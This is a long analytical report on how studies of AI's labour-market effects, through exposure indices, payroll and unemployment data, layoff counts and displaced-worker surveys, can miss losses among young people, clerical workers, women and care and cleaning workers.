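The proposal has a practical weakness, because an agency with one budget still needs one list. If it can choose among 15 published totals, from 5.5 to 74.1 million workers, it can choose the one that suits its budget. Deciding the program's purpose first would help. A program for workers whose jobs are changing now could give little weight to software that doesn't exist yet, while one that plans training years ahead could give it more. The agency could then publish the occupations that qualify under every reasonable version and have people closely review those that qualify only under some.

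The choice between versions of a usage record can matter even when the versions are highly correlated. Yin and Ogut compared the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's usage data, 14 months apart, and found that the rankings of occupations had a correlation of 0.85, but 42 percent of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Falling out of the top quarter could affect whether workers in an occupation get help.

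Publishing alternatives also can't restore work that O*NET's task lists omit, such as a receptionist's triage. If patients or clinics used Claude to judge how urgently someone needs a doctor, the records could count toward a nurse's or physician's task. No choice of credit or calibration would add them to the receptionist's score.

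## Which job losses the impact studies record

Exposure scores can only suggest where to look for job losses. To find any, researchers need data on what happened to workers, and every source leaves some people out. A count of layoffs misses the receptionist whose hours are halved, the freelancer who no longer gets letters to type for the practice where she works, and the school-leaver who never gets a job there because a retiring receptionist isn't replaced. The unemployment rate might not change in any of these cases.

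### Unemployment

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which counts people as unemployed only if they want a job and haven't found one. In their report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory prioritize unemployment because they think it captures economic harm most directly. Openings may fall in one occupation and rise in a related one, but they argue that most harmful changes should include a period when displaced workers are looking for other work. The survey also asks unemployed people about their last job, which lets researchers match them to exposure scores.

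Massenkoff and McCrory used Claude's usage records to measure workers' observed exposure to AI, then compared the most exposed quarter with the 30 percent who had no exposure. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. That would be enough to detect what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent. But that group is a quarter of American workers, or roughly 40 million people, so AI could put about 400,000 of them out of work without the study detecting it. The result is good evidence against a collapse in office employment but only weak evidence against smaller losses.

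Newer figures from the investment bank Goldman Sachs are less reassuring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that industries using more AI have had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. Goldman calls the relationship statistically significant. But computing and publishing firms are among the heaviest users of AI, and a slump there unrelated to AI could produce the same pattern.

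Unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work and students who stay in college because jobs are scarce. A bookkeeper who loses her job and starts serving coffee counts as employed, whatever the café pays her. School-leavers who can't find a first job may count as unemployed, but they have no previous occupation, so researchers can't place them in the exposed or unexposed group.

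### Young people who don't get hired

To look for some of these missing people, Massenkoff and McCrory used the same survey to track how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job each month. The share who started jobs in occupations with no observed exposure stayed at about 2 percent a month, while the share who started jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, the share starting exposed jobs has been 14 percent lower than in 2022. That fall is only just statistically significant, and the study found no such fall among workers over 25.

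The survey doesn't show what these young people did instead. Some may have kept the jobs they had, taken a different kind of job or gone back to school, and not all of those outcomes are harmful. Surveys are also prone to errors in recording when people change jobs.

### Payroll records

Payroll records cover enough workers to compare age groups, and they don't depend on people's memories. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from ADP, which provides payroll services to firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It used GPT-4's 2023 ratings to sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

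From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. The shortfall of 21 is 19 percent of 110, which is the study's headline figure. The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15 percent for the data to July 2025.

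Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. The 19 percent gap is therefore not a fall in total youth employment. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment across all ages grew by about 6 percent.

Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs didn't lose or leave them more often than before. If an employer has 100 young customer service agents and 30 leave in a year, hiring 19 replacements instead of 30 cuts the number to 89 without any layoffs. The 11 people it would otherwise have hired can't know that they missed out.

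The title of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, summarizes the paper's results. In it, "displacement" refers to people who already had jobs. If the term also includes losing the chance to enter a job, the hiring gap is itself possible evidence of displacement.

Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but it is uncertain how much of that gap AI caused. The gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Either something else is hurting young graduates, or AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic and then declined, but by November 2022 they were back to about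 their earlier relative position, and they kept falling. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, which makes AI a more plausible cause.

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large national survey. In ADP's payroll data from 2022 to 2024, young people's employment grew about 13 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. In the survey it grew only 2 points less, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. But in education, health and public administration, employment in the most exposed jobs grew 7 points less than in the least exposed in ADP's data and 25 points more in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey could explain part of this disagreement, but the payroll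 data are a poor guide to young people's jobs in clinics and schools.

ADP's sample includes few firms with under ten employees and underrepresents hotels, restaurants and shops. About 30 percent of the records have no job title, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in occupations from the same worker's records for other months where they could. Adding part-time and temporary workers gave similar results, but freelancers and people who work for cash don't appear on a payroll.

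They also found little difference in pay trends between more and less exposed jobs. But their data covered only base pay, which excludes overtime, bonuses, commissions and tips, so a clerk who loses her overtime may be worse off without any change in her record.

Two of their less prominent results matter more for workers whose jobs are labeled low-skilled. Employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men, because young women were more concentrated in the AI-exposed jobs that declined. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs also appears among workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect workers without degrees less than the headline result suggests.

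Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts evidence of rising employment across whole sectors with Tucker's finding that AI-exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT's release. Some of the trends Tucker found may have begun before the release. Both results could be true, because a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

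### Job advertisements

Job advertisements can show falling demand for workers in an occupation before payrolls change. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them, so the number of advertisements could stay steady while hiring falls. Advertisements also miss jobs that people get through a friend or relative, as some cleaners and home carers do.

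The choice of data can change a study's conclusion. Lambert and Schindler studied junior hiring using advertisements and professional profiles from social media, and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and changes in employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP's records, exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the data. Both professional profiles and ADP's sample cover low-paid work poorly.

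### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The count leaves out hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave, so it would miss most of the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

The total works out to about 5,000 layoffs a month. As of June 2026, Goldman's own model estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. The model estimates a net change and the count includes only announced cuts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that announcements miss many job losses. Even if all 208,000 people came from Massenkoff and McCrory's most exposed group and were still unemployed, they would raise its unemployment rate by only about half a percentage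 point, too little for that study to detect.

The best-known monthly count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. Employers first cited AI in 2023, and by November 2025 they had blamed it for 71,683 announced cuts, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025). They attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 that October. AI's effect on work is unlikely to have shrunk thirtyfold in five months. A few large announcements, or a change in the reasons companies prefer to give, could more easily explain the drop.

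In May, technology companies announced 38,242 job cuts, for all reasons, out of a total of 97,006. CME Group (2026) describes these figures as announcements based on state data about mass layoffs and advises caution in using them. A medical practice that dismisses its only receptionist hasn't made a mass layoff, so the figures are unlikely to include her.

Employers can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, has said that the money for these jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is replacing the workers. If a company dismisses its recruiters to pay for computer chips, the recruiters lose their jobs because of AI spending, even if no AI system does their work. A count based on companies' explanations can therefore be too high for some employers and too low for others.

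Layoff counts from years of economic growth may be a poor guide to layoffs in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A company that cuts jobs in a recession could truthfully blame the economy even if it had decided long before that software could do the work.

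### After a layoff

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys displaced workers, whatever the reason their jobs ended. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, gives the survey's total as 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 through 2025. The headline figure in the bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2026) is 3.3 million, because it covers only people who had held the job for at least three years. The main results exclude the other 4.1 million, or 55 percent of the total.

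The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) defines displaced workers as wage and salary workers aged 20 and over who lost their jobs because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. The definition excludes self-employed people and those who never got a job, regardless of why the work disappeared.

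The three-year rule excludes a larger share of workers in jobs with high turnover. If 40 percent of a call center's staff leave each year, and new and experienced workers are equally likely to go, only about 22 percent of the staff will have been there for at least three years (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the center closes, nearly four in five of its workers will be missing from the main results. But a good argument for the rule is Goldman's finding that, after earlier waves of automation, workers who had spent less time in their old jobs recovered better, probably because their skills were easier to use elsewhere.

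Even among long-tenured workers, unemployment figures miss many displaced people who are still out of work. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of long-tenured workers displaced over the previous three years had jobs again, while 17.0 percent of the men and 14.3 percent of the women had left the labor force. Nearly half of those without work therefore didn't count as unemployed. Some had probably retired. Men were slightly more likely to leave than women, so these figures don't suggest that unemployment data miss more women than men.

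Only about 49 percent of long-tenured workers who lost a full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. The rest were earning less but would appear fully recovered in a count of employment alone.

Goldman found in the same survey that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Returning to full-time work took about five weeks longer for those aged 35 and over and three weeks longer for younger people.

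Goldman's economist found the younger workers' faster recovery encouraging, while the payroll study found that young people were the ones losing out. Both findings can hold because the Goldman analysis covers young people who had jobs, and the payroll gap mostly reflects jobs that young people never got.

### Narrower jobs and work outside the payroll

A job can also get worse without ending. In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (2026), Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi used O*NET data from 2011 to 2025 to study how the requirements of American occupations have changed. For each ability, skill and area of knowledge, they multiplied the level a job requires by its importance to that job. To measure exposure to AI, they matched O*NET's descriptions of these requirements to 383 tests of AI performance. As a separate measure, they used the amount of research and news coverage about AI.

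Within an occupation, the requirements most exposed to AI tended to rise. But more exposed occupations came to need a narrower range of abilities, skills and knowledge. An accountant, for example, might need to be better at analysis but have less use for other skills. Cantarella and colleagues see this as a form of deskilling that can happen without job losses. The accountant could keep her job and salary, so the employment figures would show no loss, but she might find it harder to move to another occupation.

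This evidence is less direct than evidence from a study that follows workers. The results are associations, and the AI test scores begin only in 2023, although the changes in job requirements go back to 2011. The requirements come from O*NET, so if its ratings overlooked a receptionist's judgment throughout the period, the study couldn't show that she had lost the chance to use it.

Studies need separate data on freelancers because a client can stop sending them work without dismissing anyone. In 2024, Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied generative AI's short-term effects on freelancers in an online labor market. Data from such platforms can show changes in paid work that employers' records miss. But a freelancer who gets fewer jobs on one platform may have found clients elsewhere, and a gardener who gets work from neighbors may never use a platform.

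Service workers abroad are even harder to include in an American study. If a US bank replaced a contractor's call center in Manila with an AI system, the bank could truthfully report that it had laid off no employees, because the call center workers were never on its payroll. They aren't in the Current Population Survey either, because it covers only people in the United States. To find these losses, researchers would need the contractor's staff records or data from the Philippines.

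### The telephone operators who disappeared from the figures

Employment figures can look healthy while the people who lost their jobs do badly, as the automation of telephone operators' work shows. In 1920 about 2 percent of American working women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the leading telephone company, wanted women with quick hands, a pleasant voice and a calm temperament, and didn't hire Black operators until after 1940. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) describe this as middle-skill work, based on its requirements and pay.

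Dial telephones let callers connect local calls themselves, which nearly eliminated that work for operators. Switching an exchange to dial took only minutes, but similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and nearby Lowell in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from company archives and old newspapers, then compared smaller cities that had switched with those that hadn't. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

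Young women's overall employment, however, hardly changed. Feigenbaum and Gross looked at white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group most operators came from. Operators' share of this group's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, but the shares working as waitresses and as typists or secretaries rose by 0.8 and 0.5 points, offsetting most of the decline. Someone who looked only at how many young women had jobs would have concluded that automation did little harm.

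But most of the young women in a later census were not the ones who had lost their jobs. Suppose a town replaces 50 operators whose average age is 25. Ten years later, 15 of them are not working because they were replaced, but a new group of 25-year-olds has found jobs as typists and waitresses. The employment rate for 25-year-olds is the same as before, because the former operators are now about 35 and are no longer counted in it.

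Tracing the original operators to the next census was difficult because researchers usually match census records by name, and many women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a public genealogy website, where relatives had linked women's records from before and after marriage. This let them follow more than 27,000 operators. They compared the operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

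Operators whose city had switched to dial were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators ten years later. Few had found other jobs in the telephone industry. The switch made operators who had been over 25 about 7 points less likely to have any job. For younger operators, the effect on employment was smaller and less certain.

Those who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. On average, their new occupations paid about 5 percent less than they would otherwise be expected to earn. These figures use the typical pay for women in each occupation, so they don't include pay cuts for anyone who stayed in the same occupation.

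In a US Women's Bureau survey covering the first year, 18 of 78 displaced operators were working for the telephone company again, and 33 had jobs in other industries, including shops, offices and factories. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

The estimated change in employment for later groups of young women was close to zero, but its margin of error was large enough to include a loss as big as the fall in operator jobs. Growth in other occupations makes such a loss less likely, but the jobs young women held after a switch paid about 1 percent less on average, and about 2 percent less for those aged 16 to 20.

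Unlike dial telephones, AI affects many occupations at once, and the work usually doesn't disappear on a single day. The people most affected may also differ. Older operators suffered most from the change to dial, while today's payroll records show the largest gap among young people trying to enter jobs exposed to AI. A study that measured only hiring would have missed much of the harm to older operators.

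### Which gaps skill labels could cause

Most of these gaps have causes other than skill labels:

| Loss the figures can miss | Main reason | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A young person isn't hired | The person never held the job | Records of hiring by age |
| A worker loses a job after two years | The survey's three-year rule | Full results for all displaced workers |
| A small employer dismisses one person | Layoff counts rely on large announcements | Unemployment insurance claims |
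| A freelancer loses clients | The freelancer isn't an employee | Platform or tax records |
| A contractor abroad closes a call center | National surveys stop at the border | The contractor's staff records |
| A displaced woman changes her name | Researchers link records by name | Marriage records and family trees |
| AI replaces work in a job scored as unexposed | The exposure score is wrong | Direct observation of the work |

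Privacy and cost also limit what the studies can measure. ADP hides the identity of its clients, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check which firms had adopted AI. The Current Population Survey has too few young people in each occupation to give precise results, and a larger survey would cost more.

A rule can miss more low-status workers for reasons unrelated to how people judge their skill. The three-year rule excludes most staff at any workplace with very high turnover, whether they are call center agents or well-paid consultants. Linking records by name mainly loses women who marry, including those in highly respected jobs. Changing the operators' skill label wouldn't have made them easier to find in the census.

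Skill labels could matter most in the last row of the table, because an exposure score also determines which workers researchers use for comparison. Suppose AI raises unemployment by one percentage point among exposed workers, including some whom the score misses because official job descriptions leave out the work AI can replace. If these missed workers make up a fifth of the comparison group, that group's unemployment rises by 0.2 points. The study would then estimate AI's effect as 0.8 points instead of 1, which could be too small for a study like Massenkoff and McCrory's to detect.

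This mistake would hide some of the harm to the exposed workers too, including well-paid programmers. But it would hide more of the harm to workers in the comparison group, because the study would treat their job losses as normal changes in employment. Whether skill labels cause such mistakes depends on why the work was missing from the job descriptions.

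## Clerical and care workers as tests of the undercount claim

Most exposure indices rank clerical jobs near the top. This is the best evidence against the undercount claim, since secretaries and receptionists should be hard to find in the results if AI research overlooked jobs because women do them. Care and cleaning jobs usually rank near the bottom, so any harm AI does there is easier to miss.

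### How exposed women's jobs are

In the ILO's 2025 index, women are much more likely than men to hold jobs in the highest AI exposure group. In high-income countries, these jobs account for 9.6 percent of women's employment, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), and 3.5 percent of men's, according to Rogelberg's *AI in the workplace is nearly 3 times more likely to take* (2025). Worldwide, the shares are 4.7 percent for women and 2.4 percent for men.

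In March 2026 the ILO reported that women were more exposed than men in 88 percent of the countries it analyzed. It also put 16 percent of female-dominated occupations in its highest exposure categories, compared with 3 percent of male-dominated ones. The 16 and 3 percent figures are shares of occupations rather than workers, so an occupation with millions of office clerks counts as much as one with a few thousand specialists.

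Records of AI use show a similar pattern. In Anthropic's study, women's share of the most exposed quarter of American workers is 16 percentage points higher than their share of workers with no observed exposure.

*Algorithm and Eve*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds that women and men have roughly the same exposure on average. This can be consistent with the ILO's shares, which cover only people in the most exposed jobs. Suppose 10 of 100 women have jobs that score 0.8 and the other 90 have jobs that score 0.3, for an average of 0.35. If 100 men all have jobs that score 0.35, the averages are equal, but only women are in the high-scoring group.

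The two organizations also rank different jobs as most exposed. The OECD's measure compares the abilities a job needs with what AI can do, and its highest scores go to jobs such as chief executive, IT professional and engineer. Women hold less than 35 percent of the positions in each. Clerical jobs also score high, but the men in those top jobs help balance the women in clerical ones. The ILO's top group is mostly clerical because its index measures how far generative AI could automate each task. Anthropic's comparison leaves out the 45 percent of workers between its two groups, and the group with no exposure includes mostly male jobs such as motorcycle mechanic.

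Usage records could still understate the exposure of women's jobs if women use AI less than men who do the same work. The OECD cites a Danish study in which women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. The gap was still 17 points among people in the same workplace with similar tasks. The gap may be closing. *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* (Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins, 2026), a brief for the advocacy group National Partnership for Women & Families, cites data suggesting that women were a slight majority of ChatGPT users by July 2025. Most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, so this doesn't show that the gap has closed in offices.

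An index that covers only AI can also miss risks to men. The OECD found that men are more likely than women to have jobs at high risk of automation when the measure also includes robots and other technologies. Examples include drivers, metalworkers and laborers without a college education.

Exposure research therefore doesn't undercount women's clerical jobs. It may even overstate their exposure, as the ILO's first index did.

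### Who could cope with losing a job

A count of exposed workers treats everyone in it alike, although losing a job hurts some people much more than others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure this difference. They scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of American workers, for *adaptive capacity*, the means workers have to manage a job loss. The score has four parts:

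- Savings: the typical worker's wealth, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances.
- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's O*NET ratings match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or likely to grow.
- Location: how many jobs there are per square mile where people in the occupation live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

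Manning and Aguirre converted each of the four parts to a common scale, averaged them with equal weight, and ranked the results from 0 to 100. A score of 14 means that an occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 14 percent of American workers.

The choice of parts follows research on people who lost jobs for any reason. One cited study found that American job losers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. The evidence on savings is more mixed. Savings let people search longer and keep paying their bills, but most studies find little effect on pay in their next job.

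For exposure, Manning and Aguirre used Eloundou and colleagues' middle measure, which gives half credit to tasks that need extra software. On average, highly exposed workers had more adaptive capacity than others. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with capacity above the median. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all the workers studied, were in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. The remaining 4.5 million or so, whose occupations fell between the bottom quarter and the median, are not included in either of the study's headline figures.

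Jobs with similar exposure can be very far apart:

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (excluding legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
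| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

An exposure index would rank secretaries and marketing managers almost equally. If both groups lost their jobs, the secretaries would probably have a much harder time.

About 5.2 million of the 6.1 million workers (86 percent) are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution. Goldman and colleagues give 83 percent because they counted the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest capacity to adapt, some of which are above the cutoff for the bottom quarter. They found that women of color hold 31 percent of the jobs in those 15 occupations but less than a fifth of all jobs.

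Savings account for more of the link between exposure and capacity than transferable skills do. The correlation with exposure is 0.59 for savings and 0.23 for skills. Undervaluation can reduce savings, because someone who earns less than her work warrants has less to save. If employers underpay secretaries, the secretaries' low savings score correctly records one result of the underpayment. Having less saved also makes losing a job more harmful.

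In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (2025), the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou raised several problems with an earlier draft. He points out that a house is many families' main form of saving, so a measure that excludes it could make homeowners look poorer than they are. He would also weight the index's four parts by how much each protects people after a job loss. He notes that young workers have more of their lifetime earnings ahead of them, so an index that treats youth only as an advantage may understate what they could lose.

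### Why one version of the count is half the size

Manning and Aguirre's study also appears as a book chapter, whose abstract gives 3.3 million highly exposed workers with low capacity instead of 6.1 million. The chapter covers 300 occupations and 91.9 percent of the workforce. Neither abstract explains the difference. The chapter may use figures from an earlier draft, so the lower number isn't necessarily a correction.

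Ten of the occupations that the January 2026 paper lists as highly exposed have capacity scores below 25. Their workers add up to 6.1 million, so these ten seem to be the whole group. General office clerks and secretaries account for 4.2 million of those workers. Even if the smaller sample had dropped all eight other occupations, the remaining 4.2 million workers would still exceed 3.3 million. If employment figures were similar in both versions, at least one of the two largest occupations must have moved out of the group.

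Office clerks are the more likely of the two. Without them the total would be 3.6 million, close to the chapter's figure, and their score of 22 is just below the cutoff. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and other changes in the data or method could have produced the same result.

A change of a few points in one score shouldn't add 2.8 million people to a count of vulnerable workers or remove them from it. Manning and colleagues warn that scores for individual occupations are more sensitive to the method than the overall pattern is. The cutoff of 25 creates the same problem for receptionists. Their score of 30 keeps all 965,000 of them out of the 6.1 million, though medical receptionists may be classified as medical secretaries, whose score of 23 puts them in. An agency that wanted to help clerical workers would do better to use the scores themselves than a list of occupations that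 score below 25.

### Whether workers or their records lack transferable skills

The Brookings summary attributes the clerical workers' low scores partly to limited "skill transferability". That may be true, but the evidence consists of O*NET ratings. O*NET had no skill ratings for about 15 percent of occupations, so Manning and Aguirre estimated them from similar ones.

The paper's main tables give only combined scores, so they don't show whether secretaries rank low because of their skills, savings, age or location. Very low savings can reduce an occupation's score as much as skills that are hard to use elsewhere. Low transferability also doesn't necessarily mean low skill. Manning and Aguirre note that accountants and computer programmers get only moderate capacity scores, despite their high savings, because of specialized skills or an older workforce.

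An incomplete job description could make a worker's skills look less transferable than they are, or more. Transferability depends on *cosine similarity*, which compares the mix of skills in two jobs and equals 1 if they use the same skills in the same proportions. Suppose a receptionist's job is rated 90 for keeping records, 60 for dealing with the public and 20 for judging urgency, and someone who observes her work then corrects the urgency rating to 80. An emergency dispatcher's ratings for the same skills are 50, 70 and 90, and a filing clerk's are 90, 20 and 5. The correction raises the receptionist's similarity to the dispatcher from 0.77 to 0.95 and lowers her similarity to the filing clerk from 0.93 to 0.78.

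| Similarity of the receptionist's job to | Original ratings | Corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatcher | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Filing clerk | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The correction makes her a better match for dispatching and a worse match for filing. If there are many more filing jobs than dispatching jobs, her overall transferability score could fall, even though she has lost no ability and dispatching jobs may be less likely to be lost to AI. If every number in her profile were too low by the same proportion, correcting them wouldn't change the similarity scores. So the index is sensitive to skills that a description leaves out, but much less sensitive to a general tendency to rate a job too low.

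The formula has another weakness that could matter more for clerical workers. It counts similarity to a growing occupation as an advantage, but doesn't account for whether AI could also do that occupation's work. For example, a secretary's skills may transfer easily to a payroll office, but that office may soon install the same AI software that replaced the secretary. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index works best when someone loses a job while related occupations are stable. If AI affected most office jobs at once, the index would probably overstate how easily clerical workers could move.

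The behavior of displaced workers is better evidence than any comparison of ratings. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1.6 million periods of training in US government programs from 2012 to 2023. A later version by Hyman and colleagues reports that training raised the quarterly earnings of people from highly exposed occupations by about $900 before 2020 and by $2,900 in 2022 to 2024. Most of the improvement came from moves into less exposed occupations.

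These encouraging figures suggest that many exposed workers have abilities other employers will pay for. They don't establish that this is true of secretaries, because they combine all highly exposed occupations and because people who enroll in training may be more able or willing to change jobs than those who don't.

Even a large error in O*NET's skill ratings might only modestly change the estimated severity of a job loss. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which a 10-point increase in skill transferability was associated with earnings losses 1 to 4 percent smaller. A secretary's age and savings may matter more than how transferable her skills are.

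Exposure indices are therefore more likely to understate the severity of harm to clerical workers than the number at risk. The low capacity scores support this when it comes to savings and age, but they are weaker evidence that these workers have few skills to offer elsewhere.

### Clerical jobs that survive but get worse

The ILO expects generative AI to change the quality of jobs more widely than their number. According to UN News, it warns that partial automation could leave clerical workers with fewer responsibilities, stagnant pay and less security. Counts of jobs and layoffs would miss these changes.

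So far these are mostly predictions, but a white paper from the investment firm Apollo (2026) claims a measured effect. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and reports that real wage growth in those with high observed exposure declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The reported decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners.

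If this result holds up, most employment studies are missing a loss that falls mainly on low-paid workers. But there are reasons for caution. The study of ADP payroll records found little difference in base pay trends between more and less exposed jobs. Few service occupations have much observed exposure, so the largest figure may depend on a small number of them. Low-paid workers' wages also grew unusually fast just after the pandemic, so a return to normal growth could look like an effect of AI.

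### What low exposure says about care and cleaning

Rogelberg notes that the ILO's 2025 study doesn't mention health aides and other carers, whose jobs people consider more "AI-proof". Goldman and colleagues also think full automation of care is unlikely, because care requires physical presence, emotional intelligence and complex dealings with people. Job ratings have often given little credit for these abilities. A care worker can therefore have both a low skill label and a low exposure score because much of her work is neither academic nor done on a computer.

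A job with a low exposure score can still be unpleasant or insecure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* compared exposure with 21 O*NET ratings of working conditions, such as hazards, noise, repetition and freedom to make decisions. It identified 286 occupations with worse conditions than the median occupation and low exposure on both GPT-4's 2023 ratings and AIOE. These occupations, which include nursing assistants, housekeeping cleaners, restaurant cooks and construction laborers, accounted for about 41 million jobs in 2021, or 31.6 percent of the employment studied.

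Women hold 36.9 percent of jobs in this low-exposure group, compared with 56.1 percent in the group with higher exposure and better conditions. Black workers make up 16.2 percent of the low-exposure group and 10.9 percent of the high-exposure group. Hispanic workers make up 26.2 percent and 13.5 percent. These shares come from the occupations that the study could match to workforce data, which covered about two-thirds of the low-exposure group's employment. If exposure scores divert attention from people in hard jobs, race and ethnicity may matter at least as much as gender in who is overlooked.

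Physical work accounts for much of the association between low exposure and bad conditions. With GPT-4's ratings, the association shrank by almost three-quarters when the study adjusted for physical demands such as bending and standing. This supports the simple explanation that LLMs can't lift a patient or clean a bath, and gives little reason to think the exposure scores are biased against unpleasant jobs as such.

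The ratings of working conditions also have gaps. Housekeeping cleaners score below average on the "Dirty" scale because it measures conditions such as noise, contaminants, bad weather and cramped spaces, and does not specifically measure cleaning up after other people. The study also leaves out emotional demands, unstable schedules and job security. If a nursing assistant comforted dying patients on irregular night shifts, her score would reflect neither burden. If new software made her shifts less predictable, neither her working conditions score nor her exposure score would change.

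### Software that manages the worker

AI can change a care or cleaning job without doing any of its tasks, for example through *algorithmic management*, the use of software to schedule workers, assign their tasks, monitor them or decide their pay. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* states that a low exposure score can't show that a worker is protected from algorithmic management, because the scores cover only the worker's own tasks.

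Suppose a hotel cleaner has 14 rooms to clean and usually works along one corridor. New software sends her to whichever room a guest has just left, which adds three minutes of walking per room, or 42 minutes a day. She has to hurry to finish on time. Her tasks are the same, so her exposure score doesn't change. She keeps her job and earns the same wage for the same shift, so the change doesn't appear in payroll data either.

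This invented example describes a real practice. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* cites a 2023 study in which hotel workers proposed changes to room-assignment software because of how it affected their workload and control over their day. It also cites research on the calibration, troubleshooting and repair that new AI systems require in essential work. These studies are good evidence that the problems exist, but it would take a different kind of study to count how many cleaners have them or measure how much time they lose.

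Goldman and colleagues describe a wider range of harms, including constant surveillance, unpredictable schedules and automatic discipline. For example, software that times tasks might penalize a pregnant worker for bathroom breaks she has a right to take. They name ShiftMed, a platform for nursing shifts, among the services that use algorithms to control much of the working day. In their brief, they review other research and don't measure these effects themselves. They say only that such systems "may be disproportionately deployed" in sectors that increasingly rely on women.

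In surveys the OECD ran in early 2022, workers who used AI in finance and manufacturing were generally very positive about its effect on their working conditions, although many said they worked faster and some worried about data collection. Men who used AI were more likely than women to say it had improved their conditions, and differences in occupation explained only a quarter of that gap. The surveys did not include care or cleaning workers. A bank analyst who chooses when to use an AI tool is also in a different position from a home carer who gets their schedule from one.

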